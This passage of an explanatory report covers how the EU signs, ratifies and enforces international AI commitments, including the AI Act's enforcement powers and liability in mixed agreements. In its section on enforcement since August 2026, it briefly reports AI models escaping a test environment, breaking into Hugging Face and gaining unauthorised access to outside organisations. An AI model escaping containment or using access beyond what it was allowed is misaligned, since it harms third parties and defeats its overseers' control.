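| Canada, partnership | October 2016 | Three states missing after almost ten years |
| Canada, trade | October 2016 | Nine states missing after ten years |

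The median for these five well-known agreements is about six and a half years. The sample is small, and slow agreements attract more attention, so five to seven years is a reasonable guess for an uncontroversial AI treaty with one partner. A treaty that limited intelligence agencies or paused training could easily take more than ten. If a treaty defined a large model by the computing power typical of 2026, it would probably be obsolete before it was fully in force.

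Governments can ratify much faster when they want to. The Paris Agreement on climate change, also a mixed agreement, opened for signature in April 2016. The Union ratified it that October together with only seven of its member states. It took effect a month later because it needed ratification only by a set number of countries accounting for a set share of emissions. Every EU state had ratified it within eighteen months of its opening. A serious AI accident might create similar urgency to ratify an AI agreement.

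Ordinary efforts to speed up ratification have achieved less. In February 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that he wanted to cut ratification to one year after signing and that all 27 governments supported a faster process (Kroet, 2026, *Faster trade-deal ratification gets EU member states’ support, Šefčovič says*). Eight months later, at a summit in Montreal, the EU removed a sentence on the importance of ratifying CETA from the joint statement after member states objected that the Union should not tell them what to do, according to a 5 November report by The Canadian Press.

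For an AI treaty, it also matters which states ratify last. France has ratified neither Canadian agreement, and it has nuclear weapons, large intelligence services and Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of large models. A partner that mainly wanted a promise from France could ask for the treaty to take effect once the Union, France and a fixed number of other states had ratified, so that a delay in Cyprus or Bulgaria would not hold it up.

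## Who speaks for Europe when the AI commitment is not legally binding?

Governments have written very few treaties about AI. Most of their commitments, such as the declarations of the AI summits and the G7's code of conduct for developers, are political texts that nobody ratifies and no court enforces. A government that ignores one may annoy other governments, but it does not break the law.

The Article 218 procedure applies only to agreements that bind the Union under international law, and the EU treaties contain no separate procedure for political texts. The Court of Justice has partly filled this gap in two judgments, one on trade guidelines and one on a Swiss financial contribution.

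### The Council's approval comes first

In 2002 the Commission agreed guidelines with the United States on how each side's regulators should consult the other about technical rules for goods. France sued, arguing that the Commission had concluded an international agreement without the Council. The Court dismissed the case in *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2004) because the two sides had intended to apply the guidelines voluntarily. But it added that the lack of binding force did not by itself entitle the Commission to adopt such a text, and that the Commission still had to respect the division of powers between the institutions. The Court did not explain when this required the Commission to ask the Council first.

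The Swiss case settled this question. Switzerland has access to much of the EU's market without being a member, and the EU expects a financial contribution in return. In 2006 Switzerland promised a billion francs for the ten countries that had joined the Union two years earlier. For domestic reasons it could not accept a binding agreement, so the two sides signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. When Croatia was about to join, the Council invited the Commission to hold "the necessary discussions", and the Commission obtained another 45 million francs. National officials objected when they learned that the Commission meant to sign the new text alone. Two commissioners signed it anyway in November 2013, and the Council took the Commission to court with the support of ten governments.

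In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a text with Switzerland without the Council's approval, even though everyone agreed that the text was non-binding. The Commission argued that it had only put the Council's existing position on paper, and that representing the Union abroad is the Commission's job. The Court held that deciding whether to sign means weighing the Union's interests against those of its partner, which is policy-making and belongs to the Council. An earlier mandate cannot replace the Council's approval, because nobody can predict the final text when talks begin. To avoid harming relations with Switzerland, the Court kept the effects of the annulled decision in place until a new one could replace it.

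Eight weeks later, in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council's legal service read the judgment broadly. It concluded that the Council must explicitly authorise both the opening of talks and the signature. In its view, the rule also covers texts with many signatories and texts that a single institution or department presents as its own. Only the signature requirement comes directly from the judgment. The rest is the opinion of lawyers for the Council, which won the case, although the Court did mention that the Council defines the Union's interest when it decides to open talks. In practice, the Commission has accepted authorisation at both stages, under arrangements that the top officials of the Council, the Commission and the diplomatic service agreed in December 2017.

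The European Parliament has no vote at either step. Some legal scholars criticise the judgment for this, because a political text can shape later legislation on which the Parliament would have a full say.

### A text settled overnight

The Paris summit of February 2025 shows how the procedure works when there is enough time. The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it meant to endorse the summit's statement, and ministers authorised the talks on 2 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). National officials discussed drafts at three meetings in January and sent in comments. The Commission delivered the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit. The governments then held a written vote, which closed on 6 February after two extensions with all of them in favour,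 as the Council recorded. Italy added that it would decide later whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details.

Hosts do not always leave that much time. For the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the governments approved the negotiations and the result in a single vote that ran from a Friday to the following Monday, two days before the summit. The organisers of the 2024 Seoul summit were late in telling the Commission that they wanted documents signed, so the Commission again combined the two steps, sending its request 13 days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) proposed to let the Commission accept last-minute changes that "do not affect the substance and intent of the EU positions".

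Under such a condition, the Commission can sign a text that delegations reword overnight, for example to satisfy India, as long as the meaning stays the same. If they add a sentence committing every signatory to share the results of its safety tests, the Commission has to go back to the member states' governments before signing. Japan's delegate would need approval only from Tokyo for the same sentence.

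The Council of the European Union can approve a declaration by written vote within a day. In December 2024, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD, adopted a declaration in Belgrade. Two weeks later, on 18 December, the Council's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration* (2024) gave member governments until noon the next day to reply, and all of them agreed. The Union can therefore also approve a text after other governments have adopted it, which does little harm when the text is a political declaration.

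Late bargaining over a declaration is sometimes about who will sign it rather than what it says. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India was a day late in publishing the declaration, and its IT minister was still collecting signatories, as Arab News reported in *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published differs from the version that EU governments received on 13 February only in small language corrections, so their approval still covered it.

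If the Commission signed without approval, the partner would face little risk. In the Swiss case, the judgment came more than two and a half years after signature, and Croatia did not lose its money.

### Three member states at the G7

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the Commission and the European Council also attend for the EU. France, Germany and Italy can therefore speak for themselves as well as through the Union, while the other 24 member states have no seat and depend on the Union's representatives to speak for them.

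The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to agree on safeguards for the most advanced systems. The Commission had an early part in it. On 31 May it announced at a meeting with the United States that it would work on a code of conduct, and it then helped to draft one. The leaders agreed on two texts on 30 October:

- **The guiding principles** set out what the G7 expects of organisations that develop, supply or use advanced AI.
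- **The code of conduct** turns the principles into eleven actions for developers. They should test systems for risks before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, secure the models against theft and, where feasible, mark AI-generated content.

Both texts are voluntary. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen subscribed to the leaders' statement, and presents the texts as an international complement to the binding rules of the future AI Act. On the Council lawyers' reading of the Swiss judgment, she needed the Council's authorisation to subscribe. That same afternoon, the Council approved a different AI text, the communiqué for Bletchley.

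A Council vote is the only formal control a country such as Poland or Sweden can have over a G7 text. Japan has since opened a "Friends Group" for other governments that support the process, but its members do not decide what the G7 adopts.

### What companies report, and who checks it

The G7 asked the OECD to find out how developers were applying the code, and the OECD opened a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Companies answer seven groups of questions in their own words, from how they identify risks to how their work benefits society. The OECD publishes each company's answers in full under the company's name. Companies may update their reports every year.

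Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late 2025 there were 24, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies Fujitsu and NTT. Some were advisory firms or educational institutions, so far fewer than 24 build the most advanced models.

The OECD analysed the reports in September 2025 and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and using AI tools to help with the work. The finding relies on what the companies chose to write about themselves.

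The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. Its staff confirm only that a company has answered every question and that its links work, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). If a developer claimed to have tested whether each of its models could help with biological weapons but had tested only half of them, the OECD would still publish the report. A rival or former employee might contradict it, and a company that lied publicly could face trouble from investors or consumer regulators, but the framework gives no one the right to inspect the company.

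Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, assessed the first reporting cycle fairly positively. Companies benefited from writing the reports as well as from publishing them, because writing made them document their own practices. The framework is also flexible enough to suit very different organisations. But this flexibility can make it hard to tell which of two developers tests more thoroughly, since one may give a detailed account and the other a general statement.

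The OECD launched a second version in June 2026. It is open to organisations that deploy or supply advanced systems as well as those that develop them, and reports submitted by 1 September feed into the next review. Participation is still voluntary, and the OECD warns that it does not count as complying with any other framework. A developer therefore cannot use its report to show that it complies with the AI Act, for which the EU has a separate code of practice.

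The Union and three of its member states agreed to the Hiroshima code, but none of them has a role in checking whether companies follow it. A European government that doubted a company's report would have to use its own law to check it.

### Who signed which declaration

No EU member state is a party to the AI convention, but all 27 endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside the Union. The ERTA rule concerns only legal obligations, so member states can sign a political text even on subjects where only the Union could conclude a treaty. The duty of sincere cooperation still applies.

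| Text | Did the EU sign? | Member states that signed |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | Yes | France, Germany, Italy |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain |
| US-led declaration on military AI, November 2023 | No | Many, including Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Yes | France, Germany, Italy |
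| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | All 27 |
| A Coruña text on military AI, 2026 | No | 22 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | All 27 |

The differences between the summits mostly reflect who was invited. Twenty-eight countries took part at Bletchley, including Britain as host and six EU members. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a broader ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France invited far more governments to Paris, and 58 countries signed, though the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Both signed in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. That text was easier to accept because it mostly "takes note" of voluntary initiatives.

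The EU's signature does not fully replace a missing national one. A treaty that the Union concludes binds the member states, but a political declaration does not. At Bletchley the Union committed its own institutions, above all the Commission. Poland did not sign and so made no commitment of its own. A British official who wanted Polish cooperation on testing could cite the duty of sincere cooperation, but would do better to ask the Polish government directly.

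The summit declarations leave out military AI, the subject on which the Union is weakest. A note at the head of the Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Only states have endorsed the texts on military AI. The United States launched the first of these in February 2023. It had 45 endorsers by that November, as Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*, and 47 about a week later. It asks states to develop and use military AI responsibly and within a human chain of command, a request that could not apply to the Union because it has no army.

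### The safety institutes and the United Nations

Several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models. In Seoul, the EU and ten countries, including France, Germany and Italy, agreed to link these institutes in an international network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The initial members included the EU and France, but not Germany or Italy. The AI Office represents the EU, and France takes part through its own institute for AI evaluation and security. The other member states have to rely on the AI Office to raise their concerns and to tell them what the network has learned.

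The Council lawyers' broad reading of the Swiss judgment affects the AI Office because the Office is a department of the Commission. On that reading, it would probably need the Council's approval to sign a joint statement by the network on how to test models for dangerous abilities, even under its own name. Britain's institute, by contrast, could ask its minister. Much of the network's useful work consists of exchanging methods and results, which the AI Office can do without signing anything. The need for approval would be a burden mainly if the network began to agree on common standards.

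At the United Nations the states have the formal power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI:

- **The scientific panel** has 40 experts, who assess evidence about AI's risks and benefits. They serve in a personal capacity, so nobody on it represents Europe, or any government.
- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a meeting for governments and other interested groups. The resolution planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

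The EU is an observer in the General Assembly. Since 2011 its representatives have been able to speak early in debates and present proposals that the member states have agreed on, but they cannot vote. The 27 member states each have a vote on the future of both bodies. Under the AI convention, where none of them has a seat, they are trying to obtain 27 votes for the Union.

### What happens when the member states disagree

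One member state's disagreement need not block a Union position when the Council of the European Union can decide by majority. Bulgaria abstained when the Council settled the Union's position on a Council of Europe recommendation about equality and artificial intelligence, but the decision still passed. Bulgaria announced in a statement to the Council that it would read the word "gender" in the recommendation to mean biological sex. Although the recommendation is non-binding, the Council adopted a formal decision on it on the ground that it could have legal effects for the Union. The Council could take the same view of interpretations by the Conference of the Parties to the AI convention.

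In November 2023, less than three weeks after the G7 adopted its voluntary code, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct under the AI Act, at first without penalties. The Parliament wanted binding duties, and the Commission had just presented the G7 code as an addition to binding rules. The dispute held up the final talks on the Act for several weeks, until negotiators agreed on binding duties in December. During those weeks, the other G7 governments could not have known whether the three countries or the Commission was describing Europe's future law.

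EU states are most clearly split over military AI. Since 2023 a group of governments has held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, had a cautious outcome. REAIM (2026) recognises that military AI can help protect soldiers and civilians but can also bring risks, and calls for a better shared understanding of them. The 45 endorsers that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) include 22 EU states. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing, as are the EU and the United States.

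Four of the five border Russia and may want to avoid limits on developing weapons. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Finland has the EU's longest border with Russia and endorsed the text.

Because the text is not legally binding, the 22 member states that signed it took on no legal duty, and the five that stayed away gave up no legal right. But the split makes it harder for Europe to take a common position. Any of the five could veto a Union position on military AI. A country such as Japan, which endorsed the text, cannot treat it as a European commitment. It would have to approach Poland, which has one of the largest armies in the Union, separately.

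## Who carries out an AI commitment inside the EU, and who answers if it is broken?

In the AI convention, the EU promised other countries that public bodies and companies in its 27 member states would respect certain principles when they use AI. Under Article 3 of the Council of the EU's ratification decision, that promise must be carried out "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Germany therefore does not have to pass its own law to carry out the convention, and has little room to do so.

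Applying the convention through the AI Act makes a loose treaty easier to enforce. Parona (2025), in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, notes that the convention mostly requires its parties to achieve results by means they choose, whereas the Act has detailed duties, supervisors and fines. But where the Act exempts something, the convention has no force inside the EU unless another EU law covers it. The Act exempts most tests of unreleased AI systems, so if a developer's test exposed private records, the Union would have to meet its commitment through data protection law.

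The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission, which supervises the large general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most of the systems that people use.

### The 10^25 threshold and the AI Office's powers

Only the European Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament. A developer's duties depend largely on how much computation it used to train its model. According to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk.

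Developers may train models above the threshold, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, according to the annotated copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model itself if it learns that the provider should have reported it, and its scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to risks.

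The developer makes the first count of operations. Computation is a rough measure of what a model can do, since a smaller model with better training may be more capable. The Commission says it is reviewing the threshold, which it can change without new legislation unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If a treaty copied the 10^25 figure, its threshold would no longer match the EU's after such a change.

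The duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the AI Office can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and if necessary to its source code | The documents are not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
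| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For an order to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. It can defend itself before the Commission decides and challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

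### The code of practice

Most of the Act's duties for models are short and general, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that spells them out. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

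Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, so Meta must show its compliance in some other way. Signing does not give a company full legal protection. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

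### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He writes that the office had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have their documents ready. More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some questions concerned safety. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

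Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report.

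The disagreement is about the exemption for testing. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face breach, because it generally exempts tests done before a model's release. The Commission can argue that once a model is on sale, its provider must protect it and reduce its risks, including the risk of losing control of it. The outcome may therefore depend on whether European customers could already use the models that escaped. The Commission would not say which versions are available in the EU, but its spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

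The Commission has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates advanced models, and two months later the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. That is little more than one person per company that received a request. The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them fund research or promote the use of AI. The German MEP Axel Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

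The AI Office also depends on others to learn what has happened. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened separate channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model.

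### National authorities

Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market, and a notifying authority approves the bodies that certify some high-risk systems in advance. By March 2026 the European Commission's public list had a contact point for only eight states, three of them provisional, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

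The Future of Life Institute looked at national laws as well as the Commission's list and found more progress. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine states that had named both authorities, 12 that had named one authority or had announced or proposed something, and six that had named none. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Italy is the only one of the nine with more than ten million people. In June, Germany's parliament had not yet passed its law, and Poland's law still had to go through the upper house.

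Member states have organised supervision very differently. Cyprus gave every task to its communications commissioner, while Ireland spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies. Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, although the Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. This matters for the AI convention, which mainly concerns how public bodies use AI, because a minister who finds fault with another ministry's system has to accuse a colleague.

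The European Commission's text of *Article 70* also requires each state to staff its authorities with enough permanent experts on AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, each state must report to the Commission on whether its authorities have adequate money and people. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, in which each state has one representative, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. A partner such as Canada therefore has no simple way to find out whether Slovenia has two inspectors or 20.

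### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, six days before many of the Act's rules were due to apply. The main changes to the timetable were these:

- The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027.
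- The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.
- Companies whose systems were already on the market on 2 August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.
- A new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

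Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished one of the standards for high-risk AI.

The postponement affects the EU's promise to other countries under the AI convention. The convention could take effect in 2027, and its parties would then have to give people a way to challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their rights. The EU's main rules on the systems that make such decisions would not yet apply. Data protection law would fill part of the gap, because it already limits fully automated decisions about people.

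The amendments also moved some supervision to Brussels. *Enforcement of the AI Act* described the Commission's original proposal, and the European Commission's *Article 75* gives the final version. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model behind it. It also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance* lists the exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and those provided by police forces. For the systems it supervises, the office has the same powers as a national market surveillance authority and can make a company that breaks the rules pay for the investigation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*.

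This helps partners because they can raise a problem about the best-known chatbots in one place instead of 27. But it adds work for an office that already has few people.

### One promise, from treaty text to inspector

The convention requires each party only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that an AI system's users learn that it is not a human.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on the Act's transparency rules, but that code covers marking AI-generated content and is separate from the one for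 general-purpose models.

Suppose a Danish electricity company puts a chatbot called Mette on its website, and a customer discovers after a week of messages that Mette is not a person. The AI Office in Brussels handles the complaint if Mette is OpenAI's product running on OpenAI's model, but a Danish authority handles it if a Danish software firm built Mette on a model licensed from OpenAI, and the customer is unlikely to know which company made the model.

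In August 2026, a customer with a complaint about a Danish-built chatbot would have had nowhere to take it. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Denmark's digital ministry said it was still choosing the authorities to supervise the transparency rules. The previous government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that someone who spotted an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A Danish industry association also protested, because the state had put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and companies could not do the same.

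The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark among nine states that were ready, because a 2025 law had named its authorities. That law probably covered only the parts of the Act that applied then. Such counts can therefore overstate a state's readiness, and this one may do so for other states on the list.

A working authority can also fail to enforce the rule. If Mette belonged to a Danish tax office instead of a company, the authority might be unable to fine the office, because the Act lets each state decide how far its public bodies can face fines. The inspector might accept that Mette's answers made it obvious that no human was writing. Or the authority might have few staff and choose to focus on AI in hospitals. Any of these could leave the customer without a remedy, and the convention's parties would learn of it only if it appeared in the EU's periodic report.

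### What the Commission can do about a defaulting state

The Commission cannot appoint a Danish inspector or, outside the cases that the amendments gave to the AI Office, do the inspector's job itself. Its remedy when a member state fails to comply is the infringement procedure in Articles 258 and 260 TFEU. The Commission sends the state a letter of formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" with a deadline. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice.

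The Commission has used this procedure against states that failed to appoint supervisors under other digital laws. Agence Europe reported that it sent letters to 18 governments that had not named a coordinator for the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, states had to appoint a coordinator with full powers by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court for failing to do so.

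The procedure is slow, and the Court can fine a state at its first judgment only if the state has failed to report the laws that carry out a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win one case, and then a second after the state failed to comply, before the Court could impose a fine. The Commission can also decide not to start a case. Norway could complain to the Commission about Denmark but could not make the Commission act.

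The Commission can use the same procedure when a state breaks an international agreement that the Union has joined. In 2004 it won a case against France, where an electricity company was releasing large amounts of fresh water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille. France had broken a protocol on Mediterranean pollution to which both the European Community, the Union's predecessor, and its member states were parties. European legislation did not regulate releases of fresh water, but the Court held that the Community had an interest in seeing the whole protocol respected because European rules covered most of its field.

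A mixed AI treaty would probably work in the same way. The Commission could sue a state that ignored a clause on labelling or documentation, even if the AI Act had no identical rule. It would have a much weaker case over a clause on intelligence agencies, because the Union has no common rules in that field.

### When only the Union has signed

When the Union concludes an agreement alone, Article 216(2) TFEU binds the member states to it, but only under EU law. In *Kupferberg*, a 1982 case about German tax on Portuguese wine, the Court of Justice said that a member state carrying out the Community's agreement fulfils a duty to the foreign partner and, above all, to the Community, which has taken responsibility for keeping the agreement.

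If Denmark fails to supervise chatbots, a country that has ratified the AI convention can complain to the Union but has no claim against Denmark under the convention. The Union cannot use Danish politics as an excuse, because under international law a party may not justify breaking a treaty by its internal arrangements. This is simpler for a small partner such as Moldova, which can deal with the Union alone, but the Union cannot give orders to the Danish official who caused the problem.

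The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most experience with the question of who answers for a broken commitment. In a 2005 ruling on protected food names such as Roquefort, a WTO panel accepted the Community's explanation that national authorities act as its organs when they carry out its law, and that it is therefore responsible for their actions. A year later, another panel ruled against the Community in a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about genetically modified crops, partly because of bans that six member states had introduced. The Community was the only defendant, and it did not deny responsibility for the national bans.

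General international law is less settled. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed draft articles on when international organisations are responsible for breaking the law. The European Commission had argued that such rules suit the EU badly because it acts mostly through its member states' officials. The experts added a provision allowing for special rules between an organisation and its members, but did not say what those rules are for the EU.

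Under the AI convention, the question of who answers for a breach is mostly political, because no party can force another before a court. It would matter more under an AI agreement with binding arbitration or trade penalties, because the other party would need to know whom to sue.

### Liability and declarations of competence in mixed agreements

Under a mixed agreement the partner can choose among 28 European parties, the EU and its 27 member states, which can be confusing even though it sounds better. In 1994 the Court of Justice ruled on the Lomé Convention, an aid and trade agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. It held that the Community and its member states were jointly liable for every obligation in the convention unless the text provided otherwise. A country that did not receive promised aid could therefore turn to either, without first working out which one held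 the relevant power.

Taken literally, that rule would make the Union liable if France broke a promise about its intelligence agencies in a mixed AI treaty, even though the Union could not make France keep it. Some lawyers think joint liability goes that far unless the treaty limits it. Others think the Union and its member states each answer only for matters within their own powers. The Union would have good reason to settle the point before signing.

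The Union usually makes a declaration of competence, which tells the other parties which of the treaty's subjects belong to it and which to its member states. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) has the best-developed system. An international organisation must submit a declaration when it joins, and whoever has competence over a matter is liable for breaches concerning it. Another party can also ask the organisation or its members who is responsible for a particular matter. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are jointly liable.

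The system works well where the division of powers is clear. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised a group of West African countries about foreign vessels fishing illegally in their waters. The tribunal concluded that when the Union has made the fishing agreement, the Union rather than its member states is liable for a breach, because the Union alone has authority over fisheries conservation.

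Powers over AI would be much harder to divide in advance between the Union and its member states. A declaration made in 2021, before the AI Act, would have been out of date by August 2024. The Community warned in its 1998 UNCLOS declaration that its powers were continually developing. A partner cannot fully rely on such a document, so a rule like the one in UNCLOS, which penalises silence and contradictions, is more useful to it than a long list of subjects. The Council attached two declarations to the Union's ratification of the AI convention, on private companies and on territory. Neither divided powers, because the Union was the only European party.

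### Disputes among the Europeans

A mixed agreement also makes the member states parties to a treaty with each other, but in *Commission v Ireland* (C-459/03, the MOX Plant case) the Court of Justice largely prevented them from using such a treaty against each other.

The MOX plant was a British factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that made nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and took the United Kingdom to arbitration under UNCLOS in 2001. Both countries were then EU members, and the Community was also a party to UNCLOS. The arbitrators suspended the case in 2003 because they were unsure whether EU law allowed them to decide it. Meanwhile, the Commission sued Ireland for starting the arbitration.

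The Court ruled against Ireland in May 2006. European legislation largely covered the environmental rules Ireland relied on, so those parts of UNCLOS had become part of Community law. Only the Court of Justice may settle disputes between member states about that law. Ireland had also breached its duty to cooperate by starting the arbitration without first informing and consulting the Community institutions. It withdrew its claim the following year.

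If a mixed AI treaty set up a tribunal, Japan could use it against France over a rule that overlapped with the AI Act, but Ireland could not. For such rules, only non-EU parties could use the treaty's strongest remedy against a member state. Disputes between member states would go to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg under a different procedure.

*Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07), the PFOS case, limits what a member state can do inside a treaty's institutions. PFOS is a long-lasting chemical once common in fire-fighting foam and stain-resistant fabrics. In July 2005 Sweden proposed on its own to restrict it under the Stockholm Convention, a mixed agreement on persistent pollutants. The Community had not agreed to propose this at the time, partly because other countries might then have asked for money to help them comply.

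In 2010 the Court held that Sweden had broken its duty of sincere cooperation by acting alone, which split the Union's representation and risked binding it to a rule it had not chosen. The subject was a shared competence and the Council had adopted no formal decision against Sweden's proposal, but departing from a common strategy was enough for a breach. The parties to the convention had already added PFOS to its list in 2009.

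Under the ruling, a partner to an AI treaty can expect one European position in the treaty's meetings, which makes negotiations easier to predict. But suppose the treaty kept a list of dangerous AI capabilities and Sweden's experts were the first in Europe to find a new one. Sweden could not propose adding it if the Union had decided to wait. The Union might have sound reasons for waiting, such as cost, but the other parties would hear about the danger later than if Sweden could have proposed the listing.

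### Suing the Union and its members together

The United States took the most cautious course in its dispute over Airbus, bringing a WTO complaint about subsidies in 2004 against both the Community and the four states where Airbus builds its aircraft (France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom). The Commission asked the panel to remove the four states from the case, arguing that the Community took responsibility for all the measures. The panel refused because each state was a WTO member in its own right, and the Community's acceptance of responsibility did not reduce theirs.

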